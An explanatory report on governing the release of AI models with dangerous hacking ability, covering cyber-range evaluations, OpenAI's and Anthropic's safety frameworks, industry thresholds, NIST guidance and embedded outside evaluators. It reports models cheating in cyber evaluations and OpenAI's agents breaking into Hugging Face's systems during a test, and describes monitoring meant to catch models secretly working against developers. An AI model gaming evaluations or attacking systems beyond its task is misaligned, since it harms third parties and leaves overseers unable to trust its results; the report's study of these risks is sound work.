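# Voluntary Safety Frameworks and Binding Rules for Releasing AI Models with Dangerous Hacking Abilities

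## Why does releasing a model that can hack raise a question of governance?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, build these models and sell access to them for programming, research, office work and other uses. "Most capable" is too vague for a law, so laws usually set a threshold for training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. That number is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that more computation does not always mean more risk.

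Some AI models can now break into computer networks with little or no human help. The company that built the model normally decides whether to release it, to whom and with what restrictions. Most of those a bad decision would harm, such as a hospital with old software or a water company, have no part in making it. People therefore disagree about who should test such models and whether anyone outside the company should be able to block a release.

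Developers can produce a model that is able to hack without aiming to. ARI, a US advocacy group, cites a disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer that the hacking skill of Claude Mythos, the company's most capable model in the spring of 2026, came with a general advance in capability, without specialised training. Other companies pursuing the same general advance should presumably expect the same skill.

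### What hacking ability consists of

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find software flaws, write working exploits or attack computer networks. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

A flaw is a programming mistake that lets an outsider make software do something its makers never intended. Attackers especially value zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them, because no update protects against them yet. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to take control of a machine, and this takes several stages. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model has to reach the faulty code and crash it, then read and write memory that should be off limits, then redirect the program, and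 finally run code of the attacker's choosing.

Models differ a good deal on that last stage. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two governments' model-testing bodies, ran the test together in July 2026. They found that the most capable models completed the last stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed it for none (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

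A single exploit seldom gets an intruder to anything valuable. In a company network, the intruder has to look around, take over one machine, steal passwords from it, use them to reach the next machine, and repeat. A model that does very well on isolated puzzles may still fail at a whole operation, because small chances of failure compound over many steps. If each of 32 steps worked 96% of the time and any failure ended the attack, only about 27% of attacks would succeed. Intruders can retry a failed step, so this calculation overstates the difficulty.

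A developer cannot simply remove a model's ability to attack and keep its ability to defend, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. They must find a flaw before they can fix it, and firms hire people to attack their networks to learn where they are weak. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a two-year contest in which AI systems hunted for flaws that the organisers had planted. The seven finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws and patched 43 of those, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*.

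Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends a lot on speed, because defenders must patch every machine before attackers find one that is still unpatched. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, expects incidents to rise because attackers can now find and exploit in bulk the old weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years. He made this prediction in a speech that The Straits Times previewed in November 2026 in *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

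### How capable the models are

To test how well models carry out whole attacks, UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build for a model to break into. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections and takes 32 steps to complete, ending with the theft of data from a protected internal database. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones so that testers can score a run that stalls halfway. The model starts with access to the network, has standard hacking tools, and may use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per run.

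No model had finished the range before April 2026. That month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, completed 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3. The newer Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 runs on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems and which no model had solved before.

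Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results show that these models can complete the attack, but ten runs are too few to rank them reliably.

UK AISI also acknowledges that the test is easier than a real attack. Nobody defends the simulated network, it lacks the defensive tools that companies often run, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it a way in, but could not say whether it would get through a well-defended one. However, scores were still rising when runs hit the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have led to more successes. In July, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so interpreting a score also requires checking how the model achieved it.

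Academic testers were more cautious that summer. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June study on a different set of simulated networks, found that models exploited real web vulnerabilities and moved through company-like networks. But results varied greatly from run to run, and models struggled with long chains of steps. The study described them as "far from reliable end-to-end attackers".

That judgement was soon out of date. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. The target was the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) in the research section of a fictional company. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, got it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2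 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs fits a true success rate no lower than about 74%, which makes it much stronger evidence of reliability than three out of ten. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The fastest run cost about $50 in tokens.

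Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists substantial caveats here too: the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, automated protection ran on the machines but no security team responded, one important Windows defence was disabled, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. Both statements can be true because many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

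### What a developer can do at release, and what it can undo

These tests measure capability, which is what a model can do without restrictions. What the public can do with the model also depends on its safeguards, the measures that limit harm. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers (smaller programs that detect and block misuse), monitoring accounts, and protecting the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Safeguards can fail, for example when a user finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past them.

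A developer with a capable hacking model has roughly five choices.

| Choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold it | The developer's own staff | Nothing is out, and release remains possible later |
| Release it to vetted users | People or organisations the developer has checked, usually defenders | Each user's access |
| Release it with safeguards | Any customer, with blocks on much hacking work | Everyone's access; the developer can also tighten the blocks |
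| Release it fully | Any customer, with no special limits on hacking | Everyone's access; the developer can also add limits |
| Publish the weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing |

Developers can combine these. In a staged release, a developer gives the model to a few users first and widens access in steps, so the developer can stop if something goes wrong. Trusted access gives vetted users a version with fewer cyber restrictions than the public one.

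The biggest difference is between the last choice and the other four. As long as the model runs only on computers the developer controls, the developer can watch for misuse, repair a broken safeguard, close accounts or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are public. Users can run copies on private machines where no one can monitor them, and they can often train the model to stop refusing requests. Open weights also have benefits, such as private hosting, low cost and research that needs access to the model's internals.

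Even a closed release is only partly reversible, because users keep any exploits they wrote with the model before it was withdrawn. Competitors can also train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation, and ARI cites reports of large distillation campaigns by Chinese developers.

Withholding a model also keeps it from defenders, and it delays public access to similar hacking abilities for only a limited time. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier; through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones range in 1 of 10 runs that same month and that Moonshot later published the model's weights. Kimi K3 is now free to download, although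 it remains well behind the best closed models. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

One company's caution cannot settle how models that can hack are released. ARI calls Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back responsible, but observes that little would reliably make the next developer do the same. Those on the developers' side reply that release decisions need judgement, since a firm has to weigh how its model could help defenders against how it could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum admits that "significant" has no agreed meaning when applied to the help a model gives an attacker. A rule could leave all of that judgement to the developer, none of it, or any amount in between.

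### A scale of bindingness

Much of the argument turns on a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Frameworks usually contain capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards; OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own for hacking. How firmly any such commitment holds a developer depends on who can enforce it. From the loosest hold to the tightest, there are seven possibilities:

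1. Internal policy. The developer writes a rule for itself and may keep it private. Management can change or waive it at any time, and only people inside the company are placed to object.
2. Public pledge. The developer publishes the rule, or signs one alongside other companies. Outsiders can compare its conduct with its words, and a breach costs it reputation.
3. Agreement with a government. The developer promises a public body something specific, typically early access to a model for testing. Officials learn what the model can do, but they normally gain no power over its release.
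4. Law requiring disclosure. The developer must publish or report certain things, such as its framework or serious incidents. An authority can punish silence or falsehood, while the content of the framework stays up to the developer.
5. Law requiring a developer to follow its own plan. Departing from the framework now breaks the law. The developer still writes the framework, and can lower the bar by rewriting it unless the law limits changes.
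6. Law letting an authority stop a release. The developer needs no permission, but an authority with legal grounds can forbid, restrict or reverse the release. It has to notice the problem and act in time.
7. Preclearance. The developer may not release the model until an authority has approved it. The developer has to make the case, and delay keeps the product off the market. Many countries treat new medicines this way.

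A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority or court can enforce by punishing or stopping a breach. By this definition, the disclosure law is binding and the agreement with a government is voluntary.

Binding rules are not necessarily stricter than voluntary ones. A company's strict internal policy can stop the release of a model that a disclosure law would allow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine frontier AI frameworks that ranged from a pledge by companies to state bills and a European code. It found that all nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them.

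An authority with the power to halt a release can still cut off access to a model that runs only on the developer's servers. That power is of little use once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, so only a rule that takes effect before the weights are published could keep attackers from getting such a model.

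## What do company safety frameworks require of a model with dangerous hacking ability?

Companies have made different commitments about models that can hack. OpenAI has two written thresholds for hacking ability and requires safeguards at both. Anthropic's current policy appears to have no hacking threshold, and the company restricts hacking through a separate access programme. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have thresholds, but their wording differs so much that a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can change them. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what Californian and European law require of OpenAI.

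### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most cybercrime does far less harm, and OpenAI handles it through other safety measures.

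A model's hacking ability is "High" if it removes a bottleneck that now keeps attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The threshold for "Critical" is much higher. A model reaches it if it can write working zero-day exploits of every severity, without human help, for many critical systems that are hardened (deliberately strengthened against attack). It also reaches it if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

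*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an internet forum, called the High threshold vague. It pointed out that a model could make human hackers far more effective well before it automated their work. It also said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. That view was reasonable in 2025, but OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level in September 2026.

To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, with a score chosen in advance as a warning sign. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. If the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI can add "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts or tests by outside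 organisations. For Astra, it combined benchmarks with expert-led work against a hardened browser and operating system, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold requires judgement, because no single score is decisive.

At the High level, OpenAI must secure the model and put safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders can use it. Before large-scale use by its own staff, it must also guard against the model causing harm on its own initiative. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that it has dealt with misuse:

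- The model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks.
- Monitoring catches attackers before they do too much harm.
- Only people who can be trusted have access.

One of these may be enough for a given route to harm, so a model with very few blocks can satisfy the framework if OpenAI gives it only to well-vetted users. OpenAI took roughly this approach with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company released the Critical-rated model to a small group of customers in November.

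At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The framework does not list these safeguards, but it requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified them.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may decide without the group. They also appoint the group's members and chair. A committee of the board can review decisions and require reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision, and that power is the only real check on the chief executive in the document. No one outside the company has to approve a decision, and outside testing happens when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

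### Has OpenAI revised its framework?

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that level for Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. But when OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

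OpenAI tightened its safeguards after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test in July. It isolated the machines that run code written by its models and cut risky work off from the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for success) and all tests in which its stronger models use tools. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

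OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it. By November, it required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

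These measures are more detailed than anything in the 2025 framework, but it is unclear whether OpenAI followed that framework's rule on halting development. The company paused some training for two weeks, and delayed its largest run for longer, while it wrote and installed new controls. Some Astra training and testing continued under those controls. OpenAI could argue that it specified the safeguards and delayed any work that did not meet them. On a stricter reading, development should have stopped completely until OpenAI published a Critical standard. The framework does not settle the question because it does not specify where the standard must appear or who must accept it.

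### Anthropic's policy and its missing threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Its thresholds cover four things:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to stand in for the rare experts whom a team would need to develop new weapons of that kind
- AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out disastrous sabotage
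- AI that automates or greatly accelerates the work of top research teams

None of these thresholds is for hacking, so a model could be the best hacker in the world without reaching any of them through that skill alone. It seems to follow that no hacking threshold obliged Anthropic to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, as it did in the spring. Anthropic may have left hacking out because it reserves the policy for catastrophes on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

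The policy is also looser about testing than OpenAI's. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, but admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Anthropic assesses its own models in published Risk Reports, where it explains why it thinks the benefits of training or releasing them justify the risks. It aims to get independent reviews of these reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did several such reviews in the year to October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

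Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. One was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched what all the participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses) could find together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded this goal as complete in October 2026, ahead of its January deadline. The goal concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons rather than hacking.

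In practice, what customers can do with a Claude model's hacking skills depends on Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program has three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (October 2026). Defense Access lets security teams analyse malicious software and check their own systems for flaws. Red Team Access also allows simulated attacks on systems the customer has permission to test, though Anthropic still blocks ransomware and other work that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and goes to a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for that tier.

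The tiers make a large difference. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each:

| Access | Attempts that safeguards blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

These blocks probably matter more to an ordinary customer than anything in the Responsible Scaling Policy. But they are product rules, and no hacking threshold in that policy requires Anthropic to keep them.

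### How the companies' thresholds compare

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed its members' thresholds side by side in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*. The table below draws on that paper for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, whose wording dates from January. The Forum included only thresholds on which there is consensus, so companies may have others. It did not list consequences for each company, but wrote that crossing a threshold generally calls for more assessment or stronger safeguards, and sometimes for limits on development or release.

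| Company | Level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Removes bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Security controls; misuse safeguards before release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large internal use |
| OpenAI | Critical | Writes zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without help, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Safeguards during development too; a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
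| Anthropic | None in the current policy | – | Access tiers outside the policy |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Further assessment, safeguards or limits |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Breaks into a company-sized network with best-practice protection, from start to finish, automatically | Further assessment, safeguards or limits |
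| Meta | Cyber 2 | Finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | Further assessment, safeguards or limits |
| Microsoft | High | Gives attackers of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Further assessment, safeguards or limits |
| Microsoft | Critical | Gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in exploiting major flaws, or lets experts attack hardened targets in new ways | Further assessment, safeguards or limits |
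| Amazon | One level | Lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Further assessment, safeguards or limits |

Meta also has a level for fraud and scams that cause widespread economic damage, and Microsoft has Low and Medium levels for weaker models. xAI does not appear in the Forum's comparison of its members. The Forum's entry for Anthropic describes a "cyber operations" capability, but that description comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3 replaced later that month.

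In this table, Microsoft and OpenAI define "Critical" differently. Microsoft's Critical level includes a model that gives a beginner meaningful help in exploiting major flaws. Such a model could still fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires the ability to attack hardened systems with little or no human guidance. A "Critical" rating therefore means little without the company's definition.

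Meta's thresholds are probably the easiest to test, because they describe observable results. UK AISI's finding that the Astra models took over the Zero Energy range comes fairly close to Meta's Cyber 1 threshold, although the range was not fully protected. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on estimates of how much harm attackers would do with and without the model. That is closer to what people care about, but two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

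### How the Frontier Model Forum thinks companies should test

The Frontier Model Forum's report describes the closest thing to an agreed industry method. The Forum recommends that a company start with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they would attack and which steps they would have to complete. The company then identifies the steps that are hardest for attackers today, since help with those would do the most damage. Most of the resulting thresholds address the risk that a model will let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or the risk that it will carry out whole attacks without people.

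The Forum acknowledges that frameworks rarely discuss how highly skilled and well-funded groups, such as government hackers, might use a model. These groups could do the most harm. They may gain less from a model than a beginner would, but even a small improvement in their abilities could matter a lot, and a threshold based on beginners would miss it.

For the tests themselves, the Forum describes five methods, each with known weaknesses:

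- Capture-the-flag exercises set a model isolated hacking puzzles. They are controlled and easy to score, but solutions to some of them are online and may have been in the training data.
- Cyber ranges are more realistic, but usually nobody defends the network.
- Benchmarks use standard questions or tasks, which makes models easy to compare. They stop being informative once the best models score close to full marks.
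- Red-team exercises put security experts to work on the model by hand. Experts can find things that no fixed test covers, but their results are harder to compare.
- Controlled trials compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. This is the most direct way to measure help to a beginner, and it measures little about what a model can do alone.

Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, to see its full capability; after adding them, to see how well they work; and again close to release. The Forum wants the decision to rest on several kinds of evidence, including whether the model can find zero-days, write complex malware, or attack a hardened target on its own. It concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of results should count as crossing a threshold.

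The Forum groups safeguards by where they act. Some change the model, for instance by training it to refuse harmful requests. Others are placed around the model, such as filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Others lie outside the product, such as sharing threat information or supporting defensive research. The Forum recommends several layers but no particular set, and notes that many of these measures still need research to show that they work. Two companies could therefore follow its advice carefully, test the same model and reach different decisions about releasing it.

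### Promises that depend on rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written their competitors into their frameworks, in different ways.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. The reasoning is that restrictions on OpenAI's own model prevent less harm once another dangerous model is available. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its safeguards only if it judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

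The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would stop two companies with the same clause from reducing each other's safeguards to nothing. It offers much less protection when the rival has no meaningful safeguards, because almost any safeguards would be stronger. OpenAI could have a case for using the clause as soon as 2027 if open-weight models match the Astra models that year, as Haigh of the NCSC expects, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the conditions. Even without the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' models when deciding whether safeguards are good enough.

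Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to wait, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, ended that requirement. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix adds commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

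Its reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. The world might then be less safe than if the company had kept going.

This argument has some merit, because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives outsiders false confidence, and a weaker promise that it will keep may be more useful. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears had not yet arisen, so it gave up the firm commitment before any rival had tested it. Conditional promises also let each company wait for another to go first, if every company will be careful only once it is confident that the others are. And a company that expects to be more responsible than its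 rivals can justify almost any release by arguing that otherwise a worse company would be in the lead.

OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's change because it applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic revised its default because it thought such a situation was likely.

Both companies also say they want common rules. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI called on leading developers at the start of December to adopt shared capability thresholds and to prove they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that careful companies would not lose out commercially. If the companies are right that competition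 makes a developer lose business by being careful alone, that is a reason to doubt how well their own frameworks will hold when they stand to lose a lot.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly saw only what a company chose to show them for a particular test. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Their companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge of independent evaluation.

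Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that METR was the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

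Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that six people could not audit a frontier developer, though he still preferred six to none. Bank inspectors also work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings.

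OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is narrower. It signed agreements with four organisations, whose terms the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out in detail:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
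| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no public results on models that only staff use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

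Critics thought this fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

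The critics seem right that the agreements fall short of the pledge, because short projects with an agreed scope are not employee-like access. Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that a developer can offer much more. Still, the agreements give outsiders access to unreleased models and training records they would not otherwise see, and no law required OpenAI to sign them.

All four projects examine whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they did not, which is a sensible priority after the Hugging Face attack. But none is meant to check whether OpenAI placed a model at the right cyber threshold or whether its safeguards would stop a human attacker. thezvi complains more broadly that nobody is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A second Transluce project, planned for early 2027, should come closer to doing so, because it will include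 information on how test results affect release decisions. Neither company has given an evaluator the power to delay a release.

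## What does NIST's risk guidance ask developers to do?

A common method would make the companies' release decisions easier to compare. In the United States, the obvious body to write one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards but has no power to regulate. NIST's guidance explains in detail how a developer should study a model that could help attackers, but lets the developer decide how much risk to accept. The document that deals most directly with hacking appears to be unfinished. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

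### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It wrote the framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI, from a bank scoring loan applications to a company training a frontier model. The framework divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: the organisation sets its policies, makes particular people responsible for AI risks and decides how much risk it will tolerate.
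- Map: it works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- Measure: it tests the system and keeps track of the risks it finds.
- Manage: it ranks those risks, decides what to do about them and plans for incidents.

For a model that can hack, a developer could use the Map function to list the people likely to misuse it and the Measure function to test how well it attacks a network. But the framework sets no threshold for hacking ability, because NIST wrote it for all kinds of AI and a rule about zero-days would be irrelevant to most of its readers.

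The framework also sets no condition for release, because NIST thinks risk tolerance depends on the organisation, the use and the applicable law. NIST does advise organisations to stop developing or deploying a system that poses unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones. But each organisation judges which risks are unacceptable, so a developer could carry out all four functions conscientiously and still release a model that others consider too dangerous.

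The framework has remained in place through a change of administration. In September 2026, NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still included it, along with a concept note for a version covering critical infrastructure. The page has that title because a recent executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

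### The seven objectives of NIST AI 800-1

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is much more relevant to decisions about releasing models. The institute was the part of NIST that later became CAISI. The document defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.

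The draft covers deliberate misuse by people, not accidents, so it offers little guidance on cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, where a developer's own agents did the damage. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST and two other agencies issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents in October 2026.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute sets seven objectives:

1. Identify the risk. Before training, the developer forecasts the new model's abilities from those of similar models already in use. It then writes threat profiles, which are similar to the threat models that the Frontier Model Forum recommends.
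2. Plan. The developer works out which safeguards each dangerous ability would need, and allows time and money for them.
3. Protect the model from theft, if a stolen copy could do harm. If the risk of theft rises, the developer should change or halt development until it has dealt with the problem.
4. Measure the risk. The developer tests the model's abilities throughout development, and has a red team try to get past its safeguards. The red team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would.
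5. Reduce the risk before deployment.
6. Watch for misuse after deployment and respond to it. This includes protecting outside researchers who report flaws in good faith.
7. Disclose how it manages the risk, through regular public reports and reports of misuse.

All of this concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. That is a sensible way to judge a single release, since blocking a model achieves little if criminals already have something as good. It works less well for a series of releases, because several developers could each release a model slightly more capable than what was already available and accurately report a small marginal risk, while the total risk grew a great deal.

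The institute suggests practices for each objective and lists the records that would show a developer had followed them. A developer may use other methods, but should explain why they work at least as well. The records would be useful to an outside reviewer because they include the reasons for each deployment decision and describe test methods in enough detail to repeat, but the developer chooses who sees them.

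### How a developer should decide on deployment

The fifth objective, which contains the advice on release, asks the developer to first add safeguards in proportion to the risk and get evidence that they work before relying on them. The developer then estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with those safeguards, for each way it might deploy the model. If it can't manage that risk adequately, it should "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed".

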